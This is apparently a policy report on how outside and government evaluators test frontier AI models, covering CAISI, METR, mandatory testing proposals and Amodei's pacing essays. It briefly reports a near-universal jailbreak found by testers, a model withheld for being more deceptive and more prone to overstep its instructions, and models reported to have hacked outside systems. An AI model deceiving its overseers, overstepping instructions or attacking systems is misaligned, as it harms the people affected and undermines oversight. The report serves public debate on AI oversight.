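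The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, would prefer to keep government testing purely voluntary. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examine models before deployment since 2024. The institute warns that any power to hold up a release, however well intended, will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The June decision supports this warning, since Transformer could not tell whether the motive was safety or hostility towards Anthropic. But the decision is also evidence against relying on voluntary testing, because the administration found a power to hold up releases even though Congress had passed no law creating one. Conner would rather Congress granted a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review, and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

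A mandatory test could also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) commented on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before its release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block deployment, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

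The institute counts about five frontier labs. If each released models as often as METR assessed Anthropic's in the second half of 2026, CAISI would have roughly 48 models a year to evaluate. At 30 days each, it would need to run about four evaluations at a time. A government could afford that, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else. The institute also thought that, with so few labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than the new private industry the proposal called for.

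### Findings that changed something

Outsiders have most clearly changed labs' decisions about safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described fixing weaknesses that American and British government testers had found. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the testers found a jailbreak that worked on almost any request. OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. Outside reviewers also persuaded OpenAI to change how it retrained gpt-oss for worst-case tests.

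These findings were easy to act on because the company could confirm in minutes whether a jailbreak worked, and fixing it cost much less than delaying a model. An evaluator's judgement that a model probably belongs in a higher tier is open to dispute, and accepting it is expensive.

No developer has publicly attributed a change in a model's tier to an outside evaluator. The closest case is Anthropic's announcement on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days earlier, METR had published two reports, which included its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. Despite the timing, the public evidence does not establish that METR's reports led to the announcement. In its securities filing, Anthropic said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed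 from current models. Companies that are about to sell shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks fully, and Anthropic may have been preparing the statement before METR published anything.

The announcement had little immediate effect, even if METR did influence it. Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals but does not require it to withdraw a model, and Mythos 5.2 had come out the day before.

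The best recent example of a bad result stopping a release apparently came from a lab's own tests. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to the model's poor results on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions to get a task done.

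This is evidence that a lab will sometimes act on its own unfavorable findings at considerable cost. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for it, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The next day's news illustrates why. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI acted on one set of internal findings and disregarded another, and no outsider could make it act on either.

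Anthropic has also slowed down without an outsider forcing it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, the company's chief executive announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei wants the law to require more of this. In June he called for mandatory testing of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further, with five principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a limit on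 how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development overall.

Under these principles, companies would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the labs. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

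The important change for outside evaluators is that their access would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. METR went easy on companies in some details of its Frontier Risk Report because it depended on good relationships with them. An evaluator with a legal right to be on site would have less reason to do that. The power to block training would also make it possible to act on an alarming finding while a model was still under development, which is too late to do when the test happens just before release.

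David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually by getting rules that its competitors find harder to meet. Amodei had expected the charge, and wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic had been accused of it before for supporting regulation.

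The objection has some merit. Anthropic already has METR working in its offices and publishes risk reports, so a law that required both would require little change from it, while a competitor would have to start from nothing. A company that has written detailed proposals also has an early advantage in shaping how terms like "qualified" and "independent" are defined.

But capture explains some parts of the plan much better than others. A compulsory wait before a stronger model can help build its successor would first constrain whichever company has the strongest model, which at the end of November was arguably Anthropic. A government power to block training could stop Anthropic's next run, and the company had already faced such a decision in June. Lawmakers could also spare small companies by applying the rules only above a revenue threshold, as California did.

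In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes the September essay on different grounds. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the leadership of Amodei, whose company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf is arguing for legislation that Amodei does not control, which is compatible with most of what Amodei proposes.

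The effect of a law on embedded evaluators would therefore depend on details that a list of principles leaves open. If each company could choose its own evaluators and agree the scope with them, the law might mostly make the arrangements of 2026 official. If a public body chose the evaluators and could act on what they reported, the law would take those two decisions away from the companies. It would also give the government better information than it seems to have had in June, when a report from another company was apparently enough to take two models off the market.
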